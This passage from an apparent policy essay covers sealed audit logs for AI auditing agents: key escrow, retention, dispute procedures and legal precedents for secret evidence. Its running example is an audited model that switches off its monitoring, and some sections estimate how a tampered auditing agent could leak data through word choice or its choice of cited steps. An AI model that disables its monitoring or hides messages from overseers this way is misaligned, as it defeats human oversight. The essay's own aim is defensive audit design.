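In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, the newspaper and other publishers wanted to search OpenAI's training data for their articles. OpenAI kept the data and let the publishers' experts search it on virtual machines that OpenAI controlled, much as an auditing agent would work on a machine at the developer's site.

In a letter to the court in November 2024, the publishers' lawyers wrote that they had spent more than 150 hours on this work when OpenAI engineers erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without its folder structure and file names, so the publishers could no longer tell from it where their articles had been used and had to redo much of the work. They told the judge they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate.

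OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the publishers had requested. It said the affected drive was meant only for temporary storage, and that it had no reason to think any files were lost.

It may have been an accident, but the court would have faced the same difficulty if it had been deliberate, because the only copy of one side's work was on the other side's machine. An auditing agent can avoid this by sending encrypted entries to outside keepers while it works, on the same fixed schedule as the published hashes. If the machine fails at step 5,000, the keepers will still have nearly all the earlier entries. The five holders will already have their key shares, so the crash can't destroy the only key.

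### The objection to key escrow

Storing a spare key with a third party is called key escrow, and cryptographers have opposed it for decades. Governments have repeatedly asked for a way to read encrypted messages when they have legal authority. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Abelson, Anderson and colleagues explained why this would be dangerous. Josh Benaloh, one of the fifteen experts who wrote it, later worked on the election keys.

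They had several objections. Escrow keeps keys in existence, while good messaging systems delete them soon after use so that a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. Access for the authorities also makes software more complicated and therefore more prone to flaws. Whoever stores the keys becomes an exceptionally valuable target. And if one government can demand access, others will demand it too.

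Most of the trouble with escrow comes from scale. An escrow system for messaging would have to cover billions of conversations and answer requests from many police forces quickly, usually without the user's knowledge. A store of audit logs might hold a few hundred files and open a handful of them a year, so the key holders can keep their shares offline in a safe and take a week to respond. The developer knows the log exists, and the scheme doesn't require a back door in any ordinary product.

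The objection about deleted keys still applies, because the log preserves secrets that the secure environment would otherwise erase. A single log might contain the exact prompts that make an unreleased model switch off its monitoring, which would be very valuable to a spy.

If the same five holders serve the whole industry, a thief who breaks into three of them could open every log, even if each log has its own key. Using different panels for different audits doesn't make any particular log safer, but it reduces the number of logs a thief can open with one successful attack. The panels also shouldn't have three members in one country, because its government could then order them to open the log.

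Key escrow is therefore a smaller risk here than in messaging, but not negligible. Developers will have to decide whether the chance to contest a finding is worth that risk, and for a very sensitive model, some may prefer to accept findings without a sealed log.

### Software escrow agents

Businesses already use neutral third parties to hold valuable code. For example, a bank that depends on a supplier's program may worry that the supplier will go bankrupt and stop maintaining it. The supplier therefore deposits the source code with an escrow agent, and all three sign a contract that sets out when the agent must release it to the bank. If the supplier disputes a request for release, the agent doesn't normally decide who is right. Under the contract, the dispute goes to an arbitrator or a court.

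Such a company could store a sealed log with few changes, since it already has secure storage and standard contracts. An agent can test a source code deposit by trying to build the program, but it could not read a sealed log and could only check the signed hash of the encrypted file. The secure environment therefore has to make sure that the log is complete and that the shares work before it shuts down.

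The agent should hold the file or a key share, but preferably not both. The contract must also specify what happens if someone stops paying. If the developer pays for storage and the agent may destroy the deposit when a bill is overdue, a developer with something to hide could get rid of the log by not paying. Both sides could prevent this by paying the whole fee in advance.

### How long to keep it

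The holders may need to keep the log for longer than the few months it takes for the developer's deadline for objections and any appeal to pass. An overseer may discover a year later that a developer passed its audit by planting misleading text, and by then the log could be the only proof. Logs behind clean findings may therefore need to be kept longer than logs behind findings of failure, even though nobody contests clean findings at the time.

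Every extra year adds risk. If the 5% chance of compromise applies to each holder every year, about 23% of holders would be compromised within five years, and the chance that a thief had collected three shares of the same log would be about 8%.

Shamir's scheme lets the holders remedy this by replacing their shares with points on a new random curve that has the same height at x = 0. The key does not change, but old shares no longer work with new ones, so a thief who stole one share in 2027 and two in 2029 could not recover it. If the holders renew their shares every year and destroy the old ones, the five-year risk falls from 8% to about 0.6%.

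When the storage period ends, the holders delete their shares. Once three are deleted, the two remaining shares reveal nothing, so the log is unreadable even if a forgotten copy of the encrypted file survives. Deletion is hard to prove, because a person can swear to have deleted a share and still have a photograph of it. Benaloh and colleagues' machines could attest that they had erased their shares, which is stronger evidence if the hardware is sound.

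A court can also override a promise to delete. In May 2025, the magistrate judge in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to remove. The order lasted until that September. A judge in a lawsuit unrelated to the audit could order the holders of a log to keep their shares past the agreed date, and the developer would have to contest the order in that lawsuit.

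## Opening the log when a finding is disputed

An arbiter who has read a secret can't be made to forget it, so a dispute should begin with checks that disclose nothing. The key holders should decrypt entries only if those checks fail to settle the dispute. Both sides need to agree on the procedure before the audit, because afterwards each will know which rules would favour it.

### Who may ask, and by when

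The developer needs a right to contest a finding of failure, and the overseer needs a similar right for clean findings. Neither right would catch a false clean finding that nobody suspects. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), a proposal for checking AI companies' bills to their customers, lets a customer force an audit by challenging a bill within a set period and also has an auditor pick some bills at random. If a secure environment rechecked a random 5% of clean findings, a developer that cheated in ten audits would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of facing at least one recheck.

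American transport workers have 72 hours to ask for a second test of a positive drug sample, with exceptions if they were ill or never received the notice. A developer would need longer to ask for the log to be opened, perhaps 30 days, because it has to search its own model for the fault. An overseer that doubts a clean finding should be able to ask at any time while the key holders still have their shares.

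The party that holds the evidence needs a deadline too. In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, an audit counts as incomplete if required evidence is missing by the deadline, and a public ledger can show whether the response came in time. The consequences should depend on who is to blame. Baker and colleagues note that refusing to cooperate with inspectors can count as a sign of cheating, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a violation in itself. By the same logic, an overseer that withholds the evidence for a finding should not be allowed to rely on that finding. If the key holders lost the log by accident, the fairest remedy is a new audit.

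The developer has never seen the transcripts, so it would be unreasonable to require it to identify the faulty one. The environment could help by releasing, with the finding, a code for the main type of evidence. With eight possible types, the code would reveal only log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A signed denial should be enough to start the checks that disclose nothing. Before the log is opened, the developer should have to name a specific question that those checks left unanswered.

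Some checks don't require decrypting the log. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists several for AI systems that score grant applications, such as whether the attestation is valid and whether the approved model and instructions were loaded. The record must also carry a trusted timestamp from before the objection, because otherwise an overseer could write a log afterward to answer the complaint.

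### An appeal inside the secure environment

The open-source prototype that runs in a real TEE lets the accused party appeal without revealing the evidence to anyone. Its designers reason that if an accusation is false, there must be a fact that would disprove it. The accused party therefore has a fixed period to submit that fact or propose a follow-up question. The model inside the TEE judges the appeal under instructions that both sides signed. The accused party can't use the appeal to smuggle data out, and the accuser can't use it to widen the investigation.

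A dishonest party might submit slightly different appeals until one works. To expose this, the environment records every appeal and its result on a public ledger. For successful appeals, it also briefly notes what changed, such as a corrected spelling. Someone looking for a loophole would have a long series of rejections on record, rather than the occasional successful correction expected of an honest party.

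Contesting a finding works best when the developer already has the missing fact. In the Sarathi-Serve audit, for example, a developer could have pointed the agent to the right branch of the code. In the running example, the proof of a faulty simulated tool would be in the log, which the developer can't read. But the developer could propose asking whether, in any of the six conversations, a simulated tool returned an error that the real tool cannot produce. If the appeals model could read the sealed log inside the environment, it could answer yes or no.

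The prototype uses a publicly available model, so a developer can rehearse appeals on its own copy without the rehearsals appearing in the ledger. The model may also repeat its original mistake on appeal. The designers argue that because appeals require few resources, it is acceptable for the first test to raise more false alarms. That is reasonable for a private query, but a false finding that delays a product release does harm before anyone corrects it.

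### Running the evidence again

If the appeal fails, a secure environment can re-execute the disputed steps with the recorded prompts and seeds to test whether the six entries are genuine. If the developer says the whole log is false, the environment can also check a random sample of its steps. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for checking that a company runs the model it claims to run, gives an example in which the company cheats on 10% of requests and a check has only a 1% chance of detecting a dishonest reply. About 3,000 checks would still detect the cheating with 95% probability. That is a tiny fraction of the requests to a service that handles billions a day, but more than a third of a log with 8,192 steps.

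Re-execution does not test the agent's judgement, so the next step is to give the six transcripts to a second agent built on a different company's model. It would decide whether each transcript shows the audited model switching off its monitoring, without seeing the first agent's verdict.

Suppose all six flags are false, and the second agent repeats each mistake independently with a probability of 20%. The chance that all six flags survive is then 0.2⁶, or about one in 16,000. If the agents are so alike that the probability is 80%, the chance rises to 0.8⁶, or about 26%. These figures are only illustrations, but they show why the second agent has to be very different from the first.

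A second agent that reads only the flagged transcripts can lower the count but not raise it, which favours the developer. To find out what the first agent missed, an overseer would have to ask for a review of the other 5,994 transcripts as well, and the two sides should decide beforehand whether new flags would count.

### Three systems with duplicate samples

Drug testers and weapons inspectors use a simpler method. They divide a sample at the start and keep part of it for a second test.

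| | Anti-doping B sample | US transport split specimen | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leads to a second test | Usually a request from the athlete after the A sample tests positive | A request from the worker within 72 hours of notice | Analysis away from the site, which always takes at least two laboratories |
| Who may attend | The athlete or a representative | No one for the worker, but a different laboratory does the test | The inspected state, for analysis on site |
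| What a mismatch does | The test counts as negative, though a charge on other evidence remains possible | The first result is cancelled | No automatic effect; the results go into the inspection report |

The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets an inspected state keep part of each sample or take a duplicate, which it can test if it disputes the report.

None of the three systems seems to publish regular figures on how often the second test fails to confirm the first, though in anti-doping this is generally thought to be rare. Even an exact figure would not show how often the first test is wrong, because only some of the accused ask for a second one. A mismatch also doesn't prove that the first test was wrong, since some substances break down in storage. For this reason, the American transport rules have the second laboratory look for any trace of the drug, even below the level needed for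 a positive first test.

When a check fails to confirm a finding, it clears the person of that accusation only. The sprinter Marion Jones avoided a ban in 2006 when her B sample did not confirm a positive test for EPO, a hormone that increases red blood cell production. The next year she admitted that she had used a steroid earlier in her career.

If the second bottle is lost, the transport rules cancel the first result and require the worker to give a new sample immediately under direct observation. A lost log could similarly lead to a new audit, so that neither side would gain by losing it.

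### A log is not a second sample

In a doping test, the B sample is an untested portion of the same urine as the A sample. The log records the original investigation, so an agent that rereads it is more like a second chemist checking the first laboratory's printout. That printout will still show the drug if the first chemist contaminated the A sample.

The closest thing to an athlete's B sample is the audited model itself. If the developer keeps the exact weights and their hash matches the one in the log, a secure environment can rerun the six prompts with new random seeds. It can also correct a suspected flaw and repeat the test. Testing doesn't use up the model as it does a urine sample, so the environment can run a prompt a thousand times.

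A faulty model can still produce clean runs by chance. If the model switches off its monitoring in 3% of replies to a certain prompt, 100 new runs have about a 5% chance of showing no failure (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A rule that cancelled the finding after one clean run, like the rule for split specimens, would miss many real faults.

The effect of a mismatch should depend on which test produced it. If re-running the entry exactly, with the recorded seed, gives a different reply that neither rounding nor hardware can explain, the entry should no longer count as evidence. If runs with new seeds produce no failures, the entry should still stand as proof of one failure, but the overseer should withdraw any claim that the model fails often.

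### Opening six entries out of 8,192

Sometimes a person has to read the evidence. If each entry has its own key, the key holders can decrypt only the six disputed transcripts, and the arbiter can use a short Merkle proof to verify that each transcript belongs to the original log. The six transcripts contain about 9,000 words and take less than an hour to read, while the full log of about 12 million words would take roughly 20 working weeks.

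Opening too little of the log can mislead people, because they may draw a false conclusion from a true result if they don't see its context. In 2018, after Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury, the Russian foreign minister said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical, in the samples. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons replied that the substance was an ingredient of BZ and came from a control sample it had prepared to check the laboratories' work.

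An auditing agent may test its grader with controls, which are conversations with a known answer. Every partial opening should therefore label each control, and it should include the grader's instructions, the grades and the code of any simulated tool involved. It should also give the total numbers of probes and flags, so that the arbiter can see how common flags were.

*TRUST* (2025), a design for auditing the written reasoning of language models, limits disclosure further by giving each auditor only disconnected segments, so that none can reconstruct the whole. Similarly, six experts could each read one of the six transcripts without learning much about the overseer's method. But none of them would notice if the six were slight variations on one conversation, so at least one person needs to see them all.

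### Finding the first disputed step

Another kind of dispute arises when a second machine repeats the whole audit with the same inputs and seeds but reaches a different finding. The arbiter then needs to find where the two runs first diverged, and can do this with a method called bisection.

Each machine keeps a hash chain of its 8,192-step run. The arbiter compares the two hashes after step 4,096. If they match, the difference starts in the second half; otherwise, it starts in the first. The arbiter then compares the hashes in the middle of that half and keeps halving the range until a single step is left, which takes 13 rounds because 8,192 = 2¹³. The arbiter opens only that step and runs it on a machine that both sides trust.

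Once two chains diverge, they stay different, so comparing them at any entry shows whether they first diverged by that entry or after it. The chains must leave out anything that always changes between runs, such as the time of day. The chain that seals the log includes those times, so the harness would need a separate chain for comparing runs.

With only 8,192 steps, the arbiter could compare all the hashes, which take up 262 KB. Bisection saves more work within a step. If the disputed reply has 2,048 tokens, another 11 rounds can find the first token that differs, and further rounds can narrow the dispute to one small calculation. The arbiter could then settle the dispute even if the model is too large to run on its own computers.

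All this requires exactly reproducible steps. Bisection only shows which machine calculated correctly. If the two runs agree on every step, it can't resolve a developer's objection that the test was unfair, because there is no difference to find.

### Proving facts without opening the log

Some disputes depend on facts that a zero-knowledge proof could establish without showing anyone a transcript. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step procedure.

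1. The two sides agree on a document that fixes the secret data without revealing it. For a sealed log, the published commitment does this.
2. They agree on a program that reads the data and outputs "ok" if it passes certain checks.
3. The party with the data proves that the program outputs "ok", and the other side verifies the proof.

In the running example, a proof could cover the counts and the pass mark, and also show that the agent left the field for the reply's opening words empty in all six cases, which would rule out one of the developer's explanations. But no simple program can decide whether a reply amounts to switching off the monitoring or only describes how someone might do it.

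Whoever makes a zero-knowledge proof needs the readable log, which neither side has. The original environment could prepare a few standard proofs before it deletes the key, or the key holders could send their shares of the key to a new secure environment. But if both sides trust the environment used, it can compute the answer and attest to it with much less work. A zero-knowledge proof is worth the extra effort when one side fears that the hardware might produce a false answer.

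The size of the evidence also matters. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of proofs about secret court orders, such as a proof that two hidden documents were identical. Each proof was 287 bytes long, took up to a couple of minutes to make and took less than half a second to check. The longest message in the tests was 1,232 bytes, while a 2,000-token transcript is about 8,000 bytes. Newer methods may be faster.

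Bamberger and colleagues warn that such a proof cannot show that the secret data belong to the case. For a sealed log, the attestation has to provide that link. They also point out that several proofs about the same data can together reveal more than each does alone, and that a badly designed check is hard to correct once it has been agreed. A proof also won't reveal anything unexpected, whereas an arbiter who reads a transcript may notice an impossible date in a tool's reply that neither side had thought to ask about.

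One advantage is that the experts who write the checking program never need to see the secrets, so the work does not stop them from advising a competitor later. That would help in a field where many of the qualified people work for developers.

The police face a similar problem when they collect evidence with secret software. A defendant has a right to examine the methods behind the evidence, but disclosure could make the software useless in later investigations. In *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights*, Bitan, Canetti and colleagues (2022) built a proof of concept that proves claims about such software without revealing it. They also consider how the existence of such a method could affect cases in which nobody used it. A party that could have proved a fact without revealing its secret might have a weaker excuse for refusing to prove anything.

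### How much an opening discloses

The 40 one-word answers in Rowstron's design can reveal at most 80 bits. For text, the limit depends on how many different tokens the model can write. A vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens gives log₂ 131,072 = 17 bits per token, so six transcripts of 2,000 tokens can carry up to

6 × 2,000 × 17 = 204,000 bits.

That is 2,550 times as much as the whole question session. It is far too little for the weights of a large model, but enough for nearly 800 encryption keys of 256 bits each, or for a detailed description of a training method. Ordinary prose carries much less information than the limit. The limit matters if someone has tampered with the agent and it hides data in its choice of words.

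| What leaves the environment | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| 40 answers | 80 bits |
| Six transcripts | About 204,000 bits |
| The new text in all 8,192 steps | About 279 million bits |

Even the list of cited step numbers can leak information. There are about 2⁶⁸ ways to choose six steps out of 8,192, so an agent that had been tampered with could encode up to 68 bits by its choice of steps. The environment should therefore give this list only to the arbiter.

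These limits apply to whoever reads the material. If only the arbiter reads the six transcripts and announces one of three results (the finding is upheld, overturned or left unresolved), everyone else learns at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits from the announcement. Keeping the developer's and overseer's secrets then depends mainly on the arbiter's discretion and security.

Appeals also reveal information, which counts towards the total. The developer learns something about how the overseer's test works each time an appeal is accepted or rejected, so 40 appeals with yes-or-no results could reveal up to 40 bits. An agent that had been tampered with could also use a false finding to signal something to the overseer, such as that the developer uses a certain training method. Even if the arbiter later overturned the finding, the overseer would already have the information.

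### Fishing requests and costs

A developer might contest a finding it knows to be correct to see the overseer's probes before the next audit. An overseer might contest a clean finding to learn about an unreleased model. Lawyers call such requests fishing expeditions. The first safeguard is to open the log only to the arbiter and decide separately what the two sides may see. The second is to limit the request to the entries behind the finding and the context needed to understand them. A party that wants more should have to explain what the first entries left unresolved.

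A developer may also dispute a finding to delay its consequences. The American transport rules require employers to remove a worker from safety-sensitive duties as soon as a positive result is verified, without waiting for the second test. If a finding of failure likewise stayed in force during the dispute, a guilty developer would gain no time by objecting. But an innocent developer might have to postpone a product for weeks, so the arbiter needs a short deadline.

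The same rules handle costs sensibly. The employer must make sure the second test goes ahead even if the worker has not paid for it, but may seek repayment afterwards. An overseer could likewise pay upfront to open the log and recover the money if the finding stands. Rerunning six prompts costs little, and most of the expense would be the arbiter's and experts' time. A fee might discourage a small company with a good case but would hardly deter a large one, so limits on what a request can cover are a better protection against speculative requests.

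### A public record of secret openings

If every opening is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the log is opened rarely, as a safeguard, or routinely, as a way to read developers' secrets. Frankle and colleagues studied this problem in American surveillance cases, where judges often seal their orders so suspects don't learn of them. Courts forget about many of these orders, so they stay sealed long after the secrecy should have ended.

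Under their proposal, a judge posts a commitment to each order on a public ledger, along with at least the date its seal expires. The public can't read the order but knows it exists and when to ask for it. The police and the company that hands over the data add commitments to their own actions, with proofs that those actions match the order. The public can also ask the police to prove that they followed particular rules. If the police refuse, the request goes to a judge, who can overrule them.

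For a sealed log, the arbiter could post a commitment to each opening order, the number of entries it covers and the date when its secrecy ends. The ledger could also include totals, such as how many findings developers contested and how many were overturned. These would be some of the first figures on how often auditing agents are wrong in real disputes. Frankle and colleagues showed that courts can calculate such totals without sharing details of individual cases with each other. In their test, adding up encrypted contributions from 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds.

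An entry that named a developer would reveal that someone had disputed its audit. Frankle and colleagues saw a similar danger in areas with little crime, where suspects might guess that a new court order concerned them. They suggested signatures that show that a judge in a group signed, but not which one. If there are only a handful of audits a year, even an anonymous entry might be easy to match to a developer. The arbiter could instead publish totals once a year and post individual entries after the product's release.

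A ledger also can't reveal an opening that nobody records. In the surveillance system, the police and a company could agree to post nothing, and three of the five key holders could likewise decrypt a log in secret. Frankle and colleagues leave it to the courts to check the ledger when someone presents the data as evidence. An arbiter could similarly reject any part of a log whose opening is not on the ledger, but this would not deter someone who only wanted to read it.

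## Closed review by a judge or arbiter

Once the key holders open the six transcripts for the arbiter, someone has to decide who else may read them. Courts have several procedures for secret evidence, but most protect only one side's secrets. The transcripts contain both sides' secrets, because the probes reveal the overseer's methods and the replies reveal an unreleased model. The table shows how five existing procedures would work here.

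| Procedure | Who reads the transcripts | What the developer receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The judge | The decision | Nobody can point out what the judge has missed |
| Judge with a neutral expert or special master | The judge and the expert | The decision and an edited expert report | The choice of expert may settle the case |
| Outside lawyers and experts bound to secrecy | The judge and each side's outside team | Advice, without the secrets behind it | One careless reader can cause a leak |
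| Substitutes and summaries | The judge, and sometimes lawyers with security clearance | A summary, or an admission of certain facts | The summary may omit the detail that matters |
| Special advocates | The judge and the special advocates | A summary, if the judge allows one | The advocate can't freely ask the developer about the evidence |

### A judge reading alone

In June 2026, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court privately read ChatGPT conversations that a company had withheld in a lawsuit. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, he ruled that such conversations can count as work product, the protection at issue in *Tremblay* and *Concord*, even if a non-lawyer typed them. He ordered the company to hand over the pages that did not qualify, along with any evidence from the case that it had shared with ChatGPT. A federal court in New York had ruled in February that sharing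 material with an AI tool gives up the protection, so American courts disagree.

Judge Dorfman had to decide only what kind of document each page was, so it didn't matter whether ChatGPT's statements were true. An arbiter in the running example must instead decide whether the transcripts show a real fault, and a judge without technical help may not notice that a simulated tool returned an impossible error.

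Some judges distrust this procedure even for ordinary evidence. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), Lord Kerr of the UK Supreme Court rejected the assumption that a judge who sees everything will reach a fairer result. He warned that evidence can mislead if nobody has had a chance to challenge it. In *United States v. Daoud* (2014), an American appeals court refused to show a secret surveillance application to defence lawyers who had security clearance. Judge Ilana Rovner agreed with the result but pointed out that a defendant can hardly prove that statements in an application are false without knowing what they are. The developer is in the same position with the six transcripts.

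### The breath-test code in *State v. Chun*

A judge who needs help can appoint a neutral expert, or a special master who hears the evidence and reports to the court. The choice of person matters a great deal. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center surveyed American federal judges in the early 1990s and found that the outcome almost always agreed with the appointed expert's advice.

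*State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), a New Jersey Supreme Court case, is one of the closest precedents for a dispute over an automated finding. Twenty people accused of drunk driving challenged the Alcotest, a machine that measures alcohol in the breath. A retired judge, acting as special master, heard four months of testimony. The manufacturer, Draeger, refused to disclose the source code. The special master concluded that he could count this refusal against the machine, but he still found the machine reliable.

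Draeger then joined the case, and the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered an independent software company to review the code. The order in *State v. Chun* gave the company 90 days to report and the special master 14 days to respond. But Draeger and the defendants could not agree on a company, and the special master felt ill-equipped to choose one. The court let each side hire its own reviewer instead. The two reports conflicted, and the special master had to hear ten more days of testimony.

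Draeger's own expert found a serious error. The machine measured each breath with two sensors, one using infrared light and the other a fuel cell. If the results of the first two breaths were too far apart, it measured a third, for a total of six readings, but the program had room for only four. As a result, it could leave out the second fuel-cell reading. If that was the lowest of the six, the machine reported the next lowest instead. A driver whose two lowest readings were 0.079 and 0.081 could therefore get a result above the legal limit of 0.08 instead of below it.

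Neither reviewer noticed that the program also raised some fuel-cell readings to compensate for the cell's age. The increase could be as much as a quarter of the difference between the two sensors' readings. The court learned of this only when a Draeger programmer mentioned it near the end of his testimony. The judges accepted the adjustment as scientifically sound, although it undercut Draeger's claim that the two measurements were independent.

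An arbiter should therefore have experts read the code and should also question the people who wrote the harness and the agent's instructions. The auditing agent can't serve as a witness in the same way, because its working memory is gone and a new copy's account of what the first one did would be a guess.

The printed reports contained all six readings, so the court could order the state to recalculate the affected results. But because a newer version of the software had doubled the permitted difference between readings, some drivers never gave the third breath sample they should have given. The court excluded results outside the proper range because no calculation could show what a third sample would have contained. Similarly, an arbiter can use a sealed log to correct a miscounted score, but not to learn the result of a probe that the agent never ran.

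In a later case, the fault was outside the code. The machines' calibration depended on heating a test solution to about 34 degrees Celsius, and the special master found problems with how the state measured the temperature. Courthouse News reports expert testimony that an error of one degree could change a blood-alcohol result by 7 percent. The court overturned the defendant's conviction. In an audit, a simulated tool with the wrong settings could cause a similar error even if the harness code was correct.

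### A challenge that ran out of money

New Jersey later replaced the machine with a newer model, the Alcotest 9510, and in May 2023 the state's Supreme Court appointed a judge to examine its reliability. The court's *Notice and Order* (2025) describes more than two years of delays, mostly over who should pay the defence's experts. The appointed judge had told the state to pay. The state objected that this would give it a say in which experts the defence hired, and the Supreme Court sided with the state.

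In July 2025, the court ordered the state to pay for transcripts of the hearings but again not for experts. The defendant withdrew her challenge, and the court dismissed the case that December without deciding whether the machine was reliable. Other defendants may still challenge its reliability.

Small developers could face the same difficulty. If the developer and overseer deposit money for a neutral expert before the audit, neither can control the expert by refusing to pay. They should also agree on the expert, or on a method of choosing one, because an arbiter may feel no better equipped to choose than the special master did.

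### DNA software and the $1 million condition

A court can also let each side's outside lawyers and experts read the evidence under a protective order, which limits how they may use it and forbids them to disclose it. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) deals with what such an order should allow. After a shooting, prosecutors had used a program called TrueAllele to link Pickett to a gun and a ski mask. The program estimates how likely a person is to have contributed to a mixture of several people's DNA. Pickett's lawyers asked to examine its source code.

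The company that makes TrueAllele offered an inspection under strict conditions. An expert could read the code on a computer that the company supplied, with a company representative watching and a camera recording. The expert could take only handwritten notes and would owe an automatic $1 million for any breach. The code ran to about 170,000 lines, and the company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that a person could read ten lines an hour. At that rate, a full reading would take

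170,000 / 10 = 17,000 hours,

or about eight and a half years of full-time work. The defence expert also objected that he couldn't run the code or consult specialists in other fields by email.

The court ordered access under a more workable protective order. It told trial judges to consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and any other relevant facts. To support its decision, the court cited earlier reviews of secret software, including *Chun*, and said outside analysis in that case had revealed significant errors. That description makes the review in *Chun* sound more damaging than it was, since the New Jersey Supreme Court had found few actual errors and approved the machine with conditions.

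The judges also cited coding errors in a rival DNA program, STRmix. STRmix (2021) responded to the decision by complaining that some briefs in the case had described its software incorrectly. Prosecutors asked the judges to reconsider, arguing that testing usually reveals a fault and reading the code then confirms the cause. Perlin's version of the argument was "Lawyers read, scientists test," as quoted in Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*.

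The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a similar view of TrueAllele in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026). The defence cited an industry average of six errors per thousand lines of code, which would mean about 1,000 errors in a program of 170,000 lines. The court was not persuaded and refused to authorise what it called a "fishing expedition" through the code itself. The defence had already had access to the program's algorithm, a computer running the software, about 27,000 DNA profiles to test it with and a list of changes to the code.

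The decision is of limited help to an overseer because the defence in *Anderson* had tests available that a developer with only a one-line finding can't run. The developer has no copy of the auditing agent, the probes or the simulated tools. Giving its experts those things in a secure room might be more useful than letting them read the harness's code.

Access also does little good if nobody uses it. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), a murder case in the New Jersey Superior Court, computer scientists for the defence called a comprehensive review of the STRmix software essential, but none of them had completed one for the hearing. After twelve days of testimony and argument, the judge found the software reliable.

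Protective orders depend on every reader being careful. In Apple's patent dispute with Samsung, Samsung's law firm failed to black out all the confidential licence terms in an expert report, and the terms reached Samsung employees. The court later ordered the firm to pay Apple and Nokia about $2 million in costs. It would be safer to let the outside teams read the six transcripts only in the secure room and to check every report before it leaves.

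### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Protective orders can also cover very large collections of AI records. In the copyright litigation that includes the New York Times case, the plaintiffs wanted to study how people use ChatGPT. They asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI stores, then accepted its offer of 20 million with identifying details removed.

OpenAI later changed its offer and proposed to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. She was not convinced that users' privacy was at risk under the existing protective order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

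National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that even conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' works could help OpenAI show that it had used those works fairly. It adds that a party that controls the search tool decides what its opponent can check. If the overseer chose the search terms for a sealed log, the search might find the six failures but miss a later probe in which the agent corrected the tool and the model behaved properly. The arbiter's expert should therefore be able to search all 8,192 entries, even if the key holders release only some of them to the two sides.

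The probes and replies in the log are themselves secret, so removing names, which protected ChatGPT's users, would not protect the log. The experts would have to search it inside the secure room.

### Summaries under the Classified Information Procedures Act

American prosecutors sometimes need to prove a case without revealing intelligence to the defendant. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, they can ask the judge to let them remove classified passages from documents they must give the defence, or replace a passage with a summary or a statement admitting the facts it would tend to prove. The judge may consider this request without showing it to the defence.

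If the defence wants to use classified information in court, the judge holds a closed hearing. The prosecution can again propose a substitute, but the judge may accept it only if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence. If no substitute is good enough and the Attorney General still forbids disclosure, the judge normally dismisses the charges, but can instead impose a smaller penalty, such as deciding the disputed point against the government.

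This happened in the case of Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief charged over his statements about the Iran-Contra affair. The trial judge found the government's proposed substitutes inadequate, the Attorney General refused to release the information, and the judge dismissed the case. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1990.

In the running example, a useful substitute might be one sentence: "In four of the six conversations, the simulated tool returned an error that the real tool cannot produce." The developer could base its whole defence on this sentence without seeing any of the probes. The summary "the model ran in a simulated environment" would be true but, on its own, almost useless. How much the developer must be told is a question of due process.

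Writing a good summary would be harder than in a criminal case, where prosecutors have read the material they want to keep secret, because neither the developer nor the overseer has read the log. The arbiter's expert would have to write one summary for the developer that hides the overseer's methods and another for the overseer that hides details of the model. The expert should know each side's main arguments before starting, since a detail such as an error code may look unimportant to someone who doesn't know what the developer is trying to prove.

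### British special advocates

The UK's Justice and Security Act 2013 allows civil courts to hear national security evidence without one of the parties present. A special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, represents the excluded party's interests. The advocate can read the secret evidence, question witnesses in the closed hearing and argue that the government should disclose more. In England and Wales, the Attorney General appoints the advocate.

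Before reading the evidence, the special advocate can talk freely with the excluded party. Afterwards, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them, and the government can object. Advocates have complained that this makes it hard to get answers and may reveal their strategy to the government.

The system can expose errors that nobody else would catch. In 2006, the government gave inconsistent secret accounts of the same false passport in two national security cases. The inconsistency came to light because the same barrister happened to be the special advocate in both. A small group of advocates who worked on many audits might likewise notice that one faulty simulated tool had led to several findings, though each would then know the secrets of several developers.

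Special advocates have been among the system's strongest critics. In 2011, most of them signed a response to the government's plans for the Act, calling closed proceedings inherently unfair. They have also said they have little practical ability to call expert witnesses. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge who reviewed the Act's first five years, thought in 2022 that the procedure generally worked, but he recommended better support for the advocates.

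Lack of expert help would be a serious problem in an audit, because the people most likely to recognise an impossible tool error are the developer's own engineers. Before the special advocate reads the log, the engineers could write a list of signs that a test has gone wrong, such as file paths that do not exist in the real system. The advocate could then search the log for these signs without asking the engineers anything.

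### The Airbus and Boeing cases

Disputes between states need a procedure that does not depend on either side's courts. The World Trade Organization (WTO) developed one when the United States and the European Union accused each other of illegally subsidising Boeing and Airbus. Both cases involved information that a rival aircraft maker could have used, including prices and costs.

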